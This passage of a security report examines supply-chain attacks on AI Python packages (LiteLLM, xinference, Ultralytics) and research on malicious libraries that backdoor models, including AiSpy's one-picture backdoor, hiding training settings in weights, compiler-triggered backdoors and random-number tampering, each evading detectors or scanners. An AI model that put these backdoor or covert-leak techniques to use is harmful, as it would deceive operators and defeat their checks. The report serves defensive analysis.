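PyPI's staff also used the downloads to estimate what share of LiteLLM installs don't specify a version and so take the newest release. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, while the malicious versions averaged about 780 a minute over the 152 minutes. From this ratio, PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned. The estimate assumes that traffic on that Tuesday was close to the weekly average, which seems reasonable for a rough figure.

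FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed the malicious releases. Most set only a minimum version, and 283 set no version condition.

These two percentages are compatible because libraries and applications set versions differently. A library's author usually has to allow a range of versions, since two libraries that require different exact versions of the same package can't be installed together. An application's developer can still fix every version with a lock file, and many evidently do. But anyone who installs one of those 2,054 libraries without a lock file gets the newest version of LiteLLM that the library allows, often without knowing that LiteLLM is included. SOCRadar names DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the AI tools that install it.

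People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its developers had pinned the image's dependencies, which prevented unexpected updates. The developers had not pinned their own security scanner.

PyPI's 119,000 and FutureSearch's 46,996 count downloads, not victims. A build server may install the same package hundreds of times a day, while a company may download a package once and copy it to many machines. A participant in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* complained, fairly, that early news articles were copying figures from a download counter without naming any affected person or organization.

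PyPI received 13 reports from users, and staff took over an hour after the first one to act. Attackers poisoned telnyx, a communications library, with similar malware. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but the malicious release was still available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Automation can speed up the response to a report, but someone has to notice the malware first.

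### What the August analyses changed

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK published a list of organizations whose data the attackers seemed to hold. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported more than 2,500 organizations and 430,000 build pipelines.

According to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack* (2026), CloudSEK obtained roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. Infostealers, which analysed the raw data separately, linked 118,829 pipeline runs to nearly 2,500 organizations. One pipeline can run many times and leave several files, so the number of distinct pipelines is probably far below 434,000.

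SOCRadar then found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organizations in its version of the data, or 95%, already appeared before 24 March, when the LiteLLM releases came out. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. Most of these organizations had therefore lost data through something other than LiteLLM, and the timing points to Trivy. SecurityWeek added a note to that effect.

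Only 103 organizations first appear on 24 March. Some of them may also have been Trivy victims, and some of the other 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM later, so the data can't show how many organizations LiteLLM affected. The data also come largely from build systems, which makes them a poor guide to how many developers' laptops the malware reached. The August work revised the account of when the theft began and which tool caused most of it, but not of how long LiteLLM's malicious releases were available.

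Even an organization on the list may have suffered no further harm. CloudSEK warned that its totals describe reconstructed exposure and do not prove that attackers broke into every organization. SOCRadar had high confidence in only 56% of its matches. Corgea (2026), another security company, sensibly treats the malicious packages as proven but says each organization has to check whether it was compromised.

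SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that a break-in at a European Commission cloud account stemmed from the Trivy attack. The intruders took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Sophos, a security company, confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. These cases show that criminals used some of the stolen secrets, but they concern the wider campaign and can't be attributed to LiteLLM alone.

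### xinference and a signature that anyone could copy

On 22 April the security company JFrog described a similar attack on xinference, a package for running and serving models. Attackers had published three malicious versions, 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, under the project's real name. Satou (2026, *TeamPCP strikes again*) found the malicious code in the file that Python runs whenever a program imports the package, so starting the server was enough to trigger it.

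The code ran in a separate background process and suppressed its output and error messages. It searched for login keys, passwords, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested a server's temporary credentials from Amazon's cloud and tried to list the secrets that the server's owner stored there. A bug kept it from retrieving those secrets properly, but the other credentials could still have been valuable.

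Users noticed the attack when they saw unexplained searches for passwords on their machines. They reported it on GitHub, and the maintainers withdrew the three versions. Satou does not say when the versions were uploaded or withdrawn, so it is unclear how long users were exposed. How the attackers gained access is also unconfirmed, but Satou thinks they probably used stolen publishing credentials because that would fit TeamPCP's earlier attacks.

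That explanation depends on TeamPCP being responsible, which is doubtful. JFrog first attributed the attack to the group because the malicious code contained the comment "hacked by teampcp" and its structure resembled the LiteLLM malware. TeamPCP publicly denied responsibility the same day and blamed a copycat who had used its name and code.

Neither a criminal group's denial nor a name in a comment is, by itself, good evidence of who was responsible. Researchers had been publishing analyses of the LiteLLM malware for a month, so anyone could have imitated it. The xinference code also lacked the encryption and the backdoor of the earlier attack. Satou suggests that the group may have changed its methods, but a less skilled copycat would explain the differences just as well.

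The evidence that TeamPCP was responsible is much stronger for LiteLLM. Boost Security reports that messages on the group's Telegram channel announced a large supply-chain attack that morning and hinted at the target's popularity. Whoever had taken over the GitHub account of the chief executive of BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" on the company's repositories. At least 89 of the 123 accounts that flooded the public warning had done the same during the Trivy attack. A copycat could have faked the slogan but would have had trouble obtaining the same hijacked accounts.

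### lightning and mistralai

Attackers also poisoned lightning, a library for training PyTorch models, on 30 April and mistralai, the official Python library for using models from the French company Mistral AI, on 11 May. Version 2.4.6 of mistralai contained malicious code that ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM's notice about the attack credits Aikido Security with discovering it.

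The mistralai release was part of a larger wave of attacks, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud. Attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. SOCRadar attributes the wave to TeamPCP.

LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but its users were not exposed to the poisoned mistralai package because LiteLLM calls Mistral's web API directly and does not install the package.

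The following table compares the four attacks whose mechanism is known in at least some detail.

| Package | Entry point | Trigger | Time exposed | Target | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Public package with a private package's name | Import of triton | About five days | Login keys, environment variables, files from the home directory | A report to PyTorch's team; the finder is not named |
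| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credentials, probably through Trivy | Import of the gateway (1.82.7) or any start of Python (1.82.8) | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI | Over 50 kinds of secret, and Kubernetes clusters | A bug that overloaded machines |
| xinference | Malicious releases of the real package; route unconfirmed | Import of the package | Not stated | Cloud credentials, login keys, tokens, wallets | Users saw searches for passwords |
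| mistralai | Malicious release of the real package, in a wave of over 170 npm packages | Import of the package | Not stated | Not stated | Aikido Security's researchers |

People discovered the LiteLLM attack faster than the torchtriton attack, but these cases can't establish a trend. The torchtriton attack ran between Christmas and New Year and affected only test versions of PyTorch, while the LiteLLM malware crashed people's computers. The table also includes only attacks that somebody caught, so it would omit any quieter code that attackers slipped into a popular package undetected.

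### Why attackers want AI packages

AI packages often run on machines that store an unusual number of credentials. A machine running a gateway holds keys to many companies' models, and may also hold credentials for cloud storage, databases and the systems that deploy new software. The malware did not need to break into any of these, because the machine's owner had stored the keys where a Python program could read them.

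Build systems are even more attractive to attackers. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, which sells protection for these systems, points out in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* that every step in a pipeline can usually read the same secrets and connect freely to the internet. Some of those secrets let their holder publish packages, so one theft can lead to the next, as probably happened between Trivy and LiteLLM.

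AI keys were a small part of what the attackers collected. In Kurmi's count of CloudSEK's data, 157 organizations had leaked OpenAI keys, compared with 480 that had leaked private keys and 320 that had leaked Amazon cloud keys. Most of the affected organizations seem to have lost their data through a general-purpose security scanner, although CloudSEK called the campaign an AI supply-chain breach.

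Loose version rules make the packages easier to exploit. When 40–50% of installs take the newest release, an attacker who controls a popular package for two hours can reach tens of thousands of environments without contacting any victims. A cooldown, which makes the installer ignore very recent releases, would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, though it would also delay urgent fixes.

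It is harder to say whether attackers prefer AI packages to other popular software. Trivy and telnyx are not AI packages, and neither were most of the targets in the May wave. LiteLLM's 15 to 20 million weekly installs would make it a tempting target even if it had nothing to do with AI. To show a preference, researchers would have to compare how often attackers poison AI packages with how often they poison other packages that are as popular and as poorly protected.

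## Malicious releases built and signed by the official pipeline

In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malware as LiteLLM. The project's developers then rebuilt their release pipeline so that it no longer stored a PyPI password. In October, an attacker took over the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish malware under the project's name, so an operator who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

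### What each check proves

The simplest check compares a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one on record. If they match, the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* points out that the malicious start-up file in the March attack passed pip's hash verification, because the attackers had published the package with genuine credentials and correctly listed the file in it.

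A signer creates a digital signature by combining a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the private key signed that exact file, but not that the key's owner intended to sign it.

Trusted publishing controls who may upload to a registry. A project's owner tells PyPI which repository and workflow (the script for an automated job) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. Anyone who can edit or start the workflow can therefore publish through it.

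An attestation lets users check a package's origin later. It is a signed statement, stored with the package, that names the repository and workflow behind it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can rely on such statements:

- Build level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, known as its provenance. The record may be unsigned.
- At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign the record, which makes it hard for a developer to forge one afterwards.
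- At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts.

A separate source track, added in late 2025, covers how a project controls changes to its code. Its highest level requires two people to review each change.

None of these checks examines what the code does. If someone feeds malware into a pipeline, the pipeline can produce a valid signature and an accurate attestation for it.

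### Ultralytics and the poisoned cache

In December 2024, the official pipeline for Ultralytics, a package for detecting objects in images, built and signed malicious releases. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Users downloaded the package hundreds of thousands of times a day.

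PyPI's analysis traced the attack to a flaw in the project's GitHub automation, whereas TechRadar's earlier report describes a break-in to the project's account. The flaw let an outsider run commands in the automation by proposing a code change. The attacker used it to plant altered files in the build cache, where the pipeline keeps files from one run for use in the next. The pipeline then built the next release with these files and uploaded it through trusted publishing as usual. The public source code did not contain the miner.

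SLSA level 3 does not allow one build to poison a cache that another build uses, so a build service that met the standard should have prevented the attack. Trusted publishing could not have prevented it, because the upload came from the official workflow.

The developers removed both versions and released a clean one, but two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, appeared within days. The attacker uploaded these with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked when the project moved to trusted publishing. Requiring trusted publishing for every upload would have blocked only the second pair of releases.

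### A key that nobody revoked

An unrevoked credential was also behind LiteLLM's October compromise. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack from a master key, which LiteLLM had exposed in a public repository in May, to three stolen GitHub tokens. The maintainers published this account on 23 October to replace earlier status posts that were partly wrong. Those posts suggested that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Some news articles still give that explanation, including Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

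The key belonged to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. On 27 May, somebody committed a configuration file that contained the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the team also flagged the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

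The platform's agents needed access to GitHub to propose code changes. The developers had given the platform an organization owner's token from GitHub's command-line tool, which lets anyone who holds it act as that owner, although they could have created a service account with permission only to propose changes. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the token. With owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository, the attacker then added automated jobs that sent out secrets, and so obtained similar tokens for two engineers.

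IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes one more safeguard, in place since the March attack, that allowed only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office to publish a release. At the start of the week of the October attack, the team loosened this rule so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the maintainers' reason, a "temporary push for more frequent releases". The looser rule let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

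The status posts describe how the malware got into the build, though some details may be wrong. According to IT-Administrator's summary, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules protecting the main code branch, then replaced the release workflow. The new workflow took its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the result as version 1.107.0. The source code the project labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub stayed clean.

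### Two hours on three registries

The malicious release went to PyPI and two container image registries, Docker Hub and GitHub Container Registry. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* gives the times for each.

| Registry | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |

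In March, people who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe, but in October the same pipeline built both the package and the images. The label for version 1.107.0 pointed to the malware, and so did the general labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which move to a newer image with each release. A server that fetched "main-stable" when it restarted could therefore have received the malware even though nobody had decided to update it.

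Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid. In March, PyPI received its first report after 79 minutes. The faster detection shortened the exposure by less than an hour, because PyPI took more than an hour and a half to remove the package after the companies noticed it.

As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, so running pip to check for the infected version ran the malware again. It collected cloud credentials and the login files of AI coding assistants, and it tried to read the model providers' keys from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. A second component checked every hour for new code to run. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

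Wiz figures cited by The Vanguard USA put downloads of the malware from PyPI at about 49,000. The security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM normally gets 23 million downloads a week, or about 230,000 in the time the malware was available. Roughly a fifth of installs took the newest version, by the method PyPI's staff used in March, when the share was 40–50%. More operators may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but the two sets of figures come from different counters, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

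### Why the March hardening did not hold

In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia describes the developers' changes after March. They moved to trusted publishing, put testing and release in separate repositories, ran security scans in isolated environments, signed their container images and made the label of each numbered release permanent. They planned to add SLSA provenance but had not yet done so.

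These measures were a reasonable response to the March attack, in which attackers had uploaded packages from outside the pipeline, but they did little against someone inside it. A permanent label, for example, stops an attacker from replacing a good image later, but the first image labeled 1.107.0 was already malicious. The separate release repository belonged to the same GitHub organization as the other repositories, so the owner's stolen token worked there too.

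According to the later account, one leaked key led to the owner's token, which gave the attacker control of the repositories and a way to steal the two engineers' tokens. The controls depended on the same organization's accounts. This undermines the claim by LiteLLM's executives, in a status post on the day of the attack, that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

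The office-laptop rule was the control that depended least on a token, and the team had relaxed it days before the attack. Keeping the rule might have stopped the attack or only delayed it, since the owner of a GitHub organization can usually change the approval settings. The attacker held the owner's token for eleven days and published soon after the team relaxed the rule, which may or may not be a coincidence.

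### What the project changed afterwards

The developers began revoking every token connected to their internal systems, according to The Vanguard USA. On 23 October they replaced the key that signed their container images. Users then had to accept a new key from a repository that an attacker had recently controlled. A week later, LiteLLM published the new key's fingerprint and noted that GitHub now showed the key change as verified.

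In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. The pipeline proves its identity to a certificate service, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, signs the image and discards the key. A public log records the signature. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows that by December users were verifying images against the identity of the official release workflow on the project's main branch.

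Keyless signing leaves no key to steal, but it would probably not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker altered the official workflow and then ran it. If the altered version was on the main branch, it would have had the right identity and produced a valid signature. The public log would still have helped investigators, because nobody can erase its entries with a stolen GitHub token.

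LiteLLM also opened a private registry on 12 November that will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before the public release. The registry addresses a different danger, that attackers will study a public fix and exploit the flaw before users have updated. People who install from PyPI will wait longer for those fixes.

### Did provenance fail?

Provenance can still help expose a malicious release, even when the malware carries the project's own credentials, as it did in these two cases. Help Net Security reports that in October, the build records for LiteLLM's container image named the wrong repository, Berri-AI/litellm, as the source. The attacker had used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow logs, which limited what investigators could reconstruct, but the build records survived.

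Trusted publishing also did its narrower job of removing long-lived PyPI tokens, so the attacker had to go through the pipeline and leave these traces. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. At least for LiteLLM, provenance is better described as unused than as broken. The criticism that provenance is broken has more force for Ultralytics, because the record named the correct repository even though the malware had entered through the cache.

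An expected-source policy would have used LiteLLM's record. Under such a policy, the operator or the registry lists the repository each package should come from, and software rejects any release whose provenance names a different one. An exact comparison would catch a one-hyphen difference that a person might overlook. The check has to run outside the pipeline, where the attacker can't switch it off. The attacker, who had owner-level access, could still have evaded it by putting the malware in the real repository, but that would have exposed the code to everyone who follows the project.

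Independent rebuilding can catch both kinds of attack. Somebody other than the developer builds the package from the official source on a different system and compares the result with the published file. This works best with reproducible builds, in which the same source and tools always produce bit-for-bit identical files. Many projects' builds are not reproducible because timestamps, file order or compiler versions leave small differences. A large engine such as vLLM also takes a lot of computing time to rebuild, since most of its package is compiled code.

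TecnoAndroid reports that the LiteLLM attacker left the application's code alone and added three files to the package. Comparing the package's file list with that of a build from the clean official source would have revealed them, even if the two builds didn't match perfectly. A rebuild on a clean machine should also have exposed the Ultralytics miner. But the comparison takes time, so it can't protect anyone who installs a release in its first few minutes, and it can't detect malicious code that is in the official source.

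LiteLLM's temporary rule required two engineers to approve a release, but the attacker had both their tokens. A second approval helps only if it depends on something that a thief can't copy from a server, such as a physical security key that the approver touches for each release. No single account, including the owner's, should be able to remove the requirement. This makes releases slower, and LiteLLM's team relaxed its laptop rule after less than seven months because it wanted faster releases.

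### Few packages carry attestations, and installers rarely check them

PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. According to its review of 2025, 17% of that year's uploads had one. Projects that release often count more heavily in this figure, so the share of packages with attestations on a typical server could be higher or lower.

Few users benefit from attestations even when they exist, because at the end of 2025 pip did not check them during ordinary installation. An operator who wanted this protection had to run a separate tool and decide which publisher to expect for each package. That is manageable for one engine but much harder for the hundreds of packages it depends on.

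Python's standard lock-file format, adopted in 2025, has a field for each package's expected publisher. Installers could use it to detect automatically when a package comes from a different project's pipeline. An installer that compared only the publisher would still have accepted LiteLLM 1.107.0, because that release came from the real publisher.

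## Experiments with libraries that tamper with the model

The malicious releases of LiteLLM, xinference and torchtriton stole credentials, which required reading files outside their own package and sending data to an outside address. Monitoring tools can watch for both. A malicious library could instead change how the model behaves without doing either. Researchers have built such libraries in the laboratory, and have also shown that compilers and random-number generators can alter a model's behaviour.

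### How one package changes another

Because Python packages share memory, one package can replace a function or setting in another. Gao and colleagues show that a compromised dependency can do this as soon as a program imports it, and that the change persists when the program later imports the altered package. If the program calls one of the dependency's functions, the dependency can also change variables in the calling function, including ones it was never passed.

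In one example, the dependency changes a setting in TorchVision, PyTorch's image library. Programs usually shrink a photo before a model classifies it. A safe method averages all the pixels in each area, while a faster one keeps a few pixels and ignores the rest. With the faster method, an attacker can arrange pixels so that shrinking turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. The dependency makes the safe method's name refer to the faster method. The developer's code still names the safe method, so a reviewer who read only that code would find nothing wrong.

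In another example, the dependency disables a defence against model theft. An outsider can copy a model by sending it many inputs for which its top two answers have nearly equal probabilities, so some services measure the gap between these probabilities and reject users who send too many inputs with a small gap. The dependency replaces the function that calculates the probabilities with one that widens the gap but keeps the same top answer, so the suspicious inputs look ordinary.

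A dependency could also hide a model's weights in the pictures the model generates. A 256-by-256-pixel picture can carry 24 KB if the attacker changes only the least significant bit of each colour value. At that rate, 2 GB of weights would take about 80,000 pictures, and the service would have to deliver them in a lossless format.

These examples are proofs of concept. Gao and colleagues did not measure how often the attacks would succeed against a working service, or how many reviewers would miss the malicious code. The underlying weakness certainly exists, because it is part of how Python works.

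### More dependencies, but no more discussion of security

An attacker could add such code to any dependency. Gao and colleagues counted 305 dependencies for transformers and only 14 for requests, a widely used package for making web requests. The count for requests includes packages that only its developers need. If the count for transformers does too, an ordinary installation of transformers brings in fewer than 305.

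To find out whether machine-learning developers compensate with greater care, the researchers collected 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub, and 302,033 from 50 popular Linux projects. GPT-3.5 selected any discussion that might concern a known safeguard against supply-chain attacks, and GPT-4 then identified the safeguard. In a manual check of 200 proposed changes, this method found 97.8% of the relevant ones, and 78.9% of those it flagged were relevant, so its totals are probably about a quarter too high.

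The two groups discussed security about equally often. Security's share of discussions was 3.1% for transformers, 1.4% for PyTorch and 0.9% for Keras, another framework. Pinning versions was the most common topic, with at least ten discussions in 21 of the machine-learning projects, but most developers wanted it for reproducible results rather than for protection against attackers. No project had as many as ten discussions about registering a package name before an attacker does, the measure PyTorch's team took in response to the torchtriton attack.

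The share of discussions is only a rough measure of care because maintainers often handle serious flaws in private until a fix is ready, and this method can't count those conversations. The researchers' evidence about decisions is more direct. PyTorch's maintainers accepted 64% of the security-related changes they finished reviewing, compared with about 75–90% in most projects. They rejected two proposals to remove optional dependencies, although the proposals mentioned the risk of supply-chain attacks.

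### A backdoor from one poisoned picture

An attacker can also interfere with training. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious extension to ONNX Runtime, an open-source runtime that executes models on many kinds of hardware and can also train them. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer can support every chip. For speed, runtimes let these extensions work directly on the model's data in memory.

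During training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. It then updates the weights. AiSpy reads and alters values between the calculation and the update.

The researchers used this access to strengthen a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label pictures correctly unless they contain a small white square, which makes it give the attacker's chosen label. Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding pictures with the trigger and the wrong label to the training data. They often need to poison 5% to 10% of the data, but a contributor to a public dataset typically controls less than 0.1%.

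With AiSpy, an accomplice contributes a poisoned picture that also carries a faint pattern spread across all its pixels. The extension checks each training picture for this pattern, which survives cropping and colour changes because it depends little on any single pixel. When the extension finds a match, it removes the pattern, puts the picture into many later batches, and increases its effect on the weights. It keeps the gradients within their normal range so that they don't look suspicious.

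The researchers tested two existing backdoor methods on three image datasets with ResNet-18, a small image classifier. BadNet uses a visible white square as its trigger, while WaNet slightly warps the picture. The table shows how often the model assigned the attacker's label to pictures containing the trigger after training with a single poisoned picture.

| Dataset | BadNet alone | BadNet with AiSpy | WaNet alone | WaNet with AiSpy |
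|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

*(A)iSpy* reports success above 97% on all three datasets, but its detailed results reach that level only on CIFAR-10. The effect is still very large, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than 2 percentage points.

The explanation of how much amplification this took is less convincing. According to the study, a single sample is 0.02% of the data, and a 1,000-fold amplification raises it to an effective 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one picture is 0.002% of them, and the same amplification would give only 2%. The researchers may have counted only one of the ten classes, or the backdoor may need less amplification than they thought.

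Two filters that look for poisoned training data found at least 90% of the poisoned CIFAR pictures when these made up 2.5% or more of the data. They found almost none at 0.5% or below, as expected, because such filters rely on groups of similar pictures and a single picture doesn't form one. The finished model still contains the backdoor, however. WaNet evaded three checks of the model, as it was designed to, but AiSpy would not help the cruder BadNet backdoor evade them.

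### Leaking the training settings

Rahaman and colleagues also used AiSpy to leak training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size. Companies often keep these secret because finding good settings can take weeks of GPU time. AiSpy reads the settings during training and hides them in the finished model, so it doesn't need to open a network connection.

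The extension can hide the settings in the model in two ways. If the company will publish the weights, the extension makes tiny changes to them and spreads each bit of the message over 1,024 weights. If outsiders will only be able to query the model, the extension trains it to answer a few unusual questions with code words. An accomplice who has the list of questions and code words can then recover all the settings with nine queries.

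The researchers tested five language models on up to four text datasets each, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran the weight-based method three times on each configuration and recovered every bit in all 57 runs. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024. The code words also gave the correct settings in all 19 configurations.

The hidden message was only 14 bits long. It identified one of 7,104 combinations of five settings, and the attackers had to agree on the list of possible values beforehand. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model could leak something as large as its training data in this way.

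The study also overstates the benefit of the best settings by comparing them with settings chosen at random. In one test with LLaMA-2-7B, the largest of the five models, perplexity was 24.6 before training, 385 after training with the random settings, and 11 after training with the best ones. A developer would have seen that the random settings were making the model much worse and tried others.

Further training on clean data began to erase the code words after about ten passes through the data, but the message in the weights survived 200 passes. An operator who wanted to remove the code words would have to do the extra training on a separate, clean system, since the malicious extension could otherwise add them again.

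### What the malware scanners missed

Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware-analysis tools on the AiSpy files, and none identified them as malicious. ClamAV compared the files with more than 3.6 million signatures of known malware, and YARA applied 12,549 rules. Some of the tools detected features such as the ability to start other processes, but harmless software has these too.

The researchers acknowledge that no public rule describes a malicious runtime extension, so this result reflects a gap in the rules more than the quality of the scanners. Signature scanners usually miss new malware until somebody has studied it and written a rule for it. A clean scan therefore gives an operator almost no evidence that a runtime extension is safe.

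Better rules may not solve the problem, because AiSpy multiplies, compares and copies numbers just as a legitimate extension does. The researchers also tried a detector that used the timing and activity of each layer of the model, but it scored 0.492 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Inspecting the trained image classifier did not help either. It had the same 49 operations and file size as a clean one, because AiSpy had acted during training.

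### How realistic is the attack?

An attacker who can install AiSpy could instead steal passwords or copy the weights, as earlier attackers did with far simpler code. Rahaman and colleagues reply that network monitoring might detect the theft, while AiSpy could stay hidden for the whole training run. Staying hidden matters to a patient attacker, such as a rival company or a government. The criminals behind the LiteLLM attack had less need for patience, because they collected valuable credentials within hours.

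The backdoor and the leak also depend on something outside the runtime. For the backdoor, the extension and the poisoned picture must reach the same victim and share a secret pattern. This is much harder than uploading a bad package and waiting. AiSpy's simpler attacks, such as disrupting training or changing the labels of one group of examples, don't have this requirement.

An extension's access also depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime's training mode exposes gradients and weights at a convenient point. In PyTorch, malicious code would have to attach to particular parts of the model through documented hooks. A plugin for TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference runtime, receives only the inputs it has declared, and only when the finished model runs. An attack that succeeds in ONNX Runtime may therefore work less well elsewhere. A server that only runs finished models, like the vLLM example, isn't exposed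 to the training attacks, though a malicious Python package could still alter the server's variables.

The researchers first simulated the attacks in Python and then built them into ONNX Runtime, where the success rates were the same to one decimal place. Both versions started from the same partly trained model and used the same data and random seed, so the match shows that the ONNX Runtime version works but doesn't independently confirm the results.

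### A model that changes when somebody compiles it

Software that contains no malicious code can also alter a model. A deep-learning compiler translates a model into instructions that run faster on a particular chip, partly by combining and reordering calculations. The new order causes rounding differences, as grouping requests can in vLLM, but these are normally too small to change an image classifier's answer.

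Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, trained models to exploit the tiny differences that compiling introduces into a model's calculations. They placed a threshold inside the model so that a picture with the attacker's trigger would usually cross it only in the compiled version. Later layers turned this difference into the attacker's chosen answer.

The tests covered six image models and three official, unmodified compilers, including PyTorch's own. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked on 96.6% to 100% of pictures. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled versions of each model gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time, so a routine comparison would have shown almost no difference.

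The malicious component here is the downloaded model. Neither checking that the compiler is genuine nor thoroughly testing the model before compilation would help. Testing the compiled model might help, but Chen and colleagues ran the detectors only before compilation, so it is unclear whether they would have found the backdoor afterwards. Some detectors may not work on compiled models, which lack information that the originals contain. Additional training reduced the backdoor's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24% in three tests, still above chance.

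The researchers also searched 100 popular models from Hugging Face for accidental triggers and found them in 31. This is less alarming than it sounds because the triggers were large and the researchers had to look for pictures on which a model was almost tied between two labels, so that a rounding difference could change the result.

### Tampering with random numbers

Machine-learning programs use random numbers to set a model's initial weights, shuffle training data and generate images. The numbers usually come from a formula that starts with a value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the formula can calculate the whole sequence. A malicious package could therefore control part of a program's behaviour by replacing the formula or choosing the seed.

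In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked randomised smoothing, a method that tests how stable a model's answer is by adding random noise to its input. They could make the test unreliable by changing one bit in every 64 inside the random-number generator. An attacker could use this to make a fragile model appear safe.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture. The malicious code supplied the same noise every time. If the user typed the prompt the attacker expected, the generator produced the exact picture the attacker had chosen, even though its weights had not changed. With other prompts, the similarity to that picture was only 0.22 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. This contradicts the paper's claim that the attack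 works regardless of the prompt.

You and colleagues also call the attack "inherently undetectable", which is hard to accept, because anyone who ran the same prompt twice and got identical pictures would have good reason to suspect the random numbers.

Some frameworks generate weak random numbers even when no one has tampered with them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined the random number generators in popular machine-learning software and found that none of the developers reported running the standard statistical tests on them. TensorFlow Federated trains a model on data from many users and adds random noise to protect their privacy. It takes the seed for some of that noise from the server's clock. A participant who could guess the server's start time to within ten seconds would have about 10 million possible seeds, few enough to test them all. The participant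 could then subtract the noise and possibly reconstruct private data.

### No known attack outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a real attack in which a malicious package secretly altered a model. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks had targeted the operating system, and the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and xinference fit that pattern. The closest case Gao and colleagues cite is a 2024 incident at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. Reviewing downloaded packages would not have prevented this insider sabotage.

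The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened, because a slightly worse model is hard to notice. But attackers have easier ways to profit from a compromised package, so there may be few cases to find.

### Defences that the researchers propose

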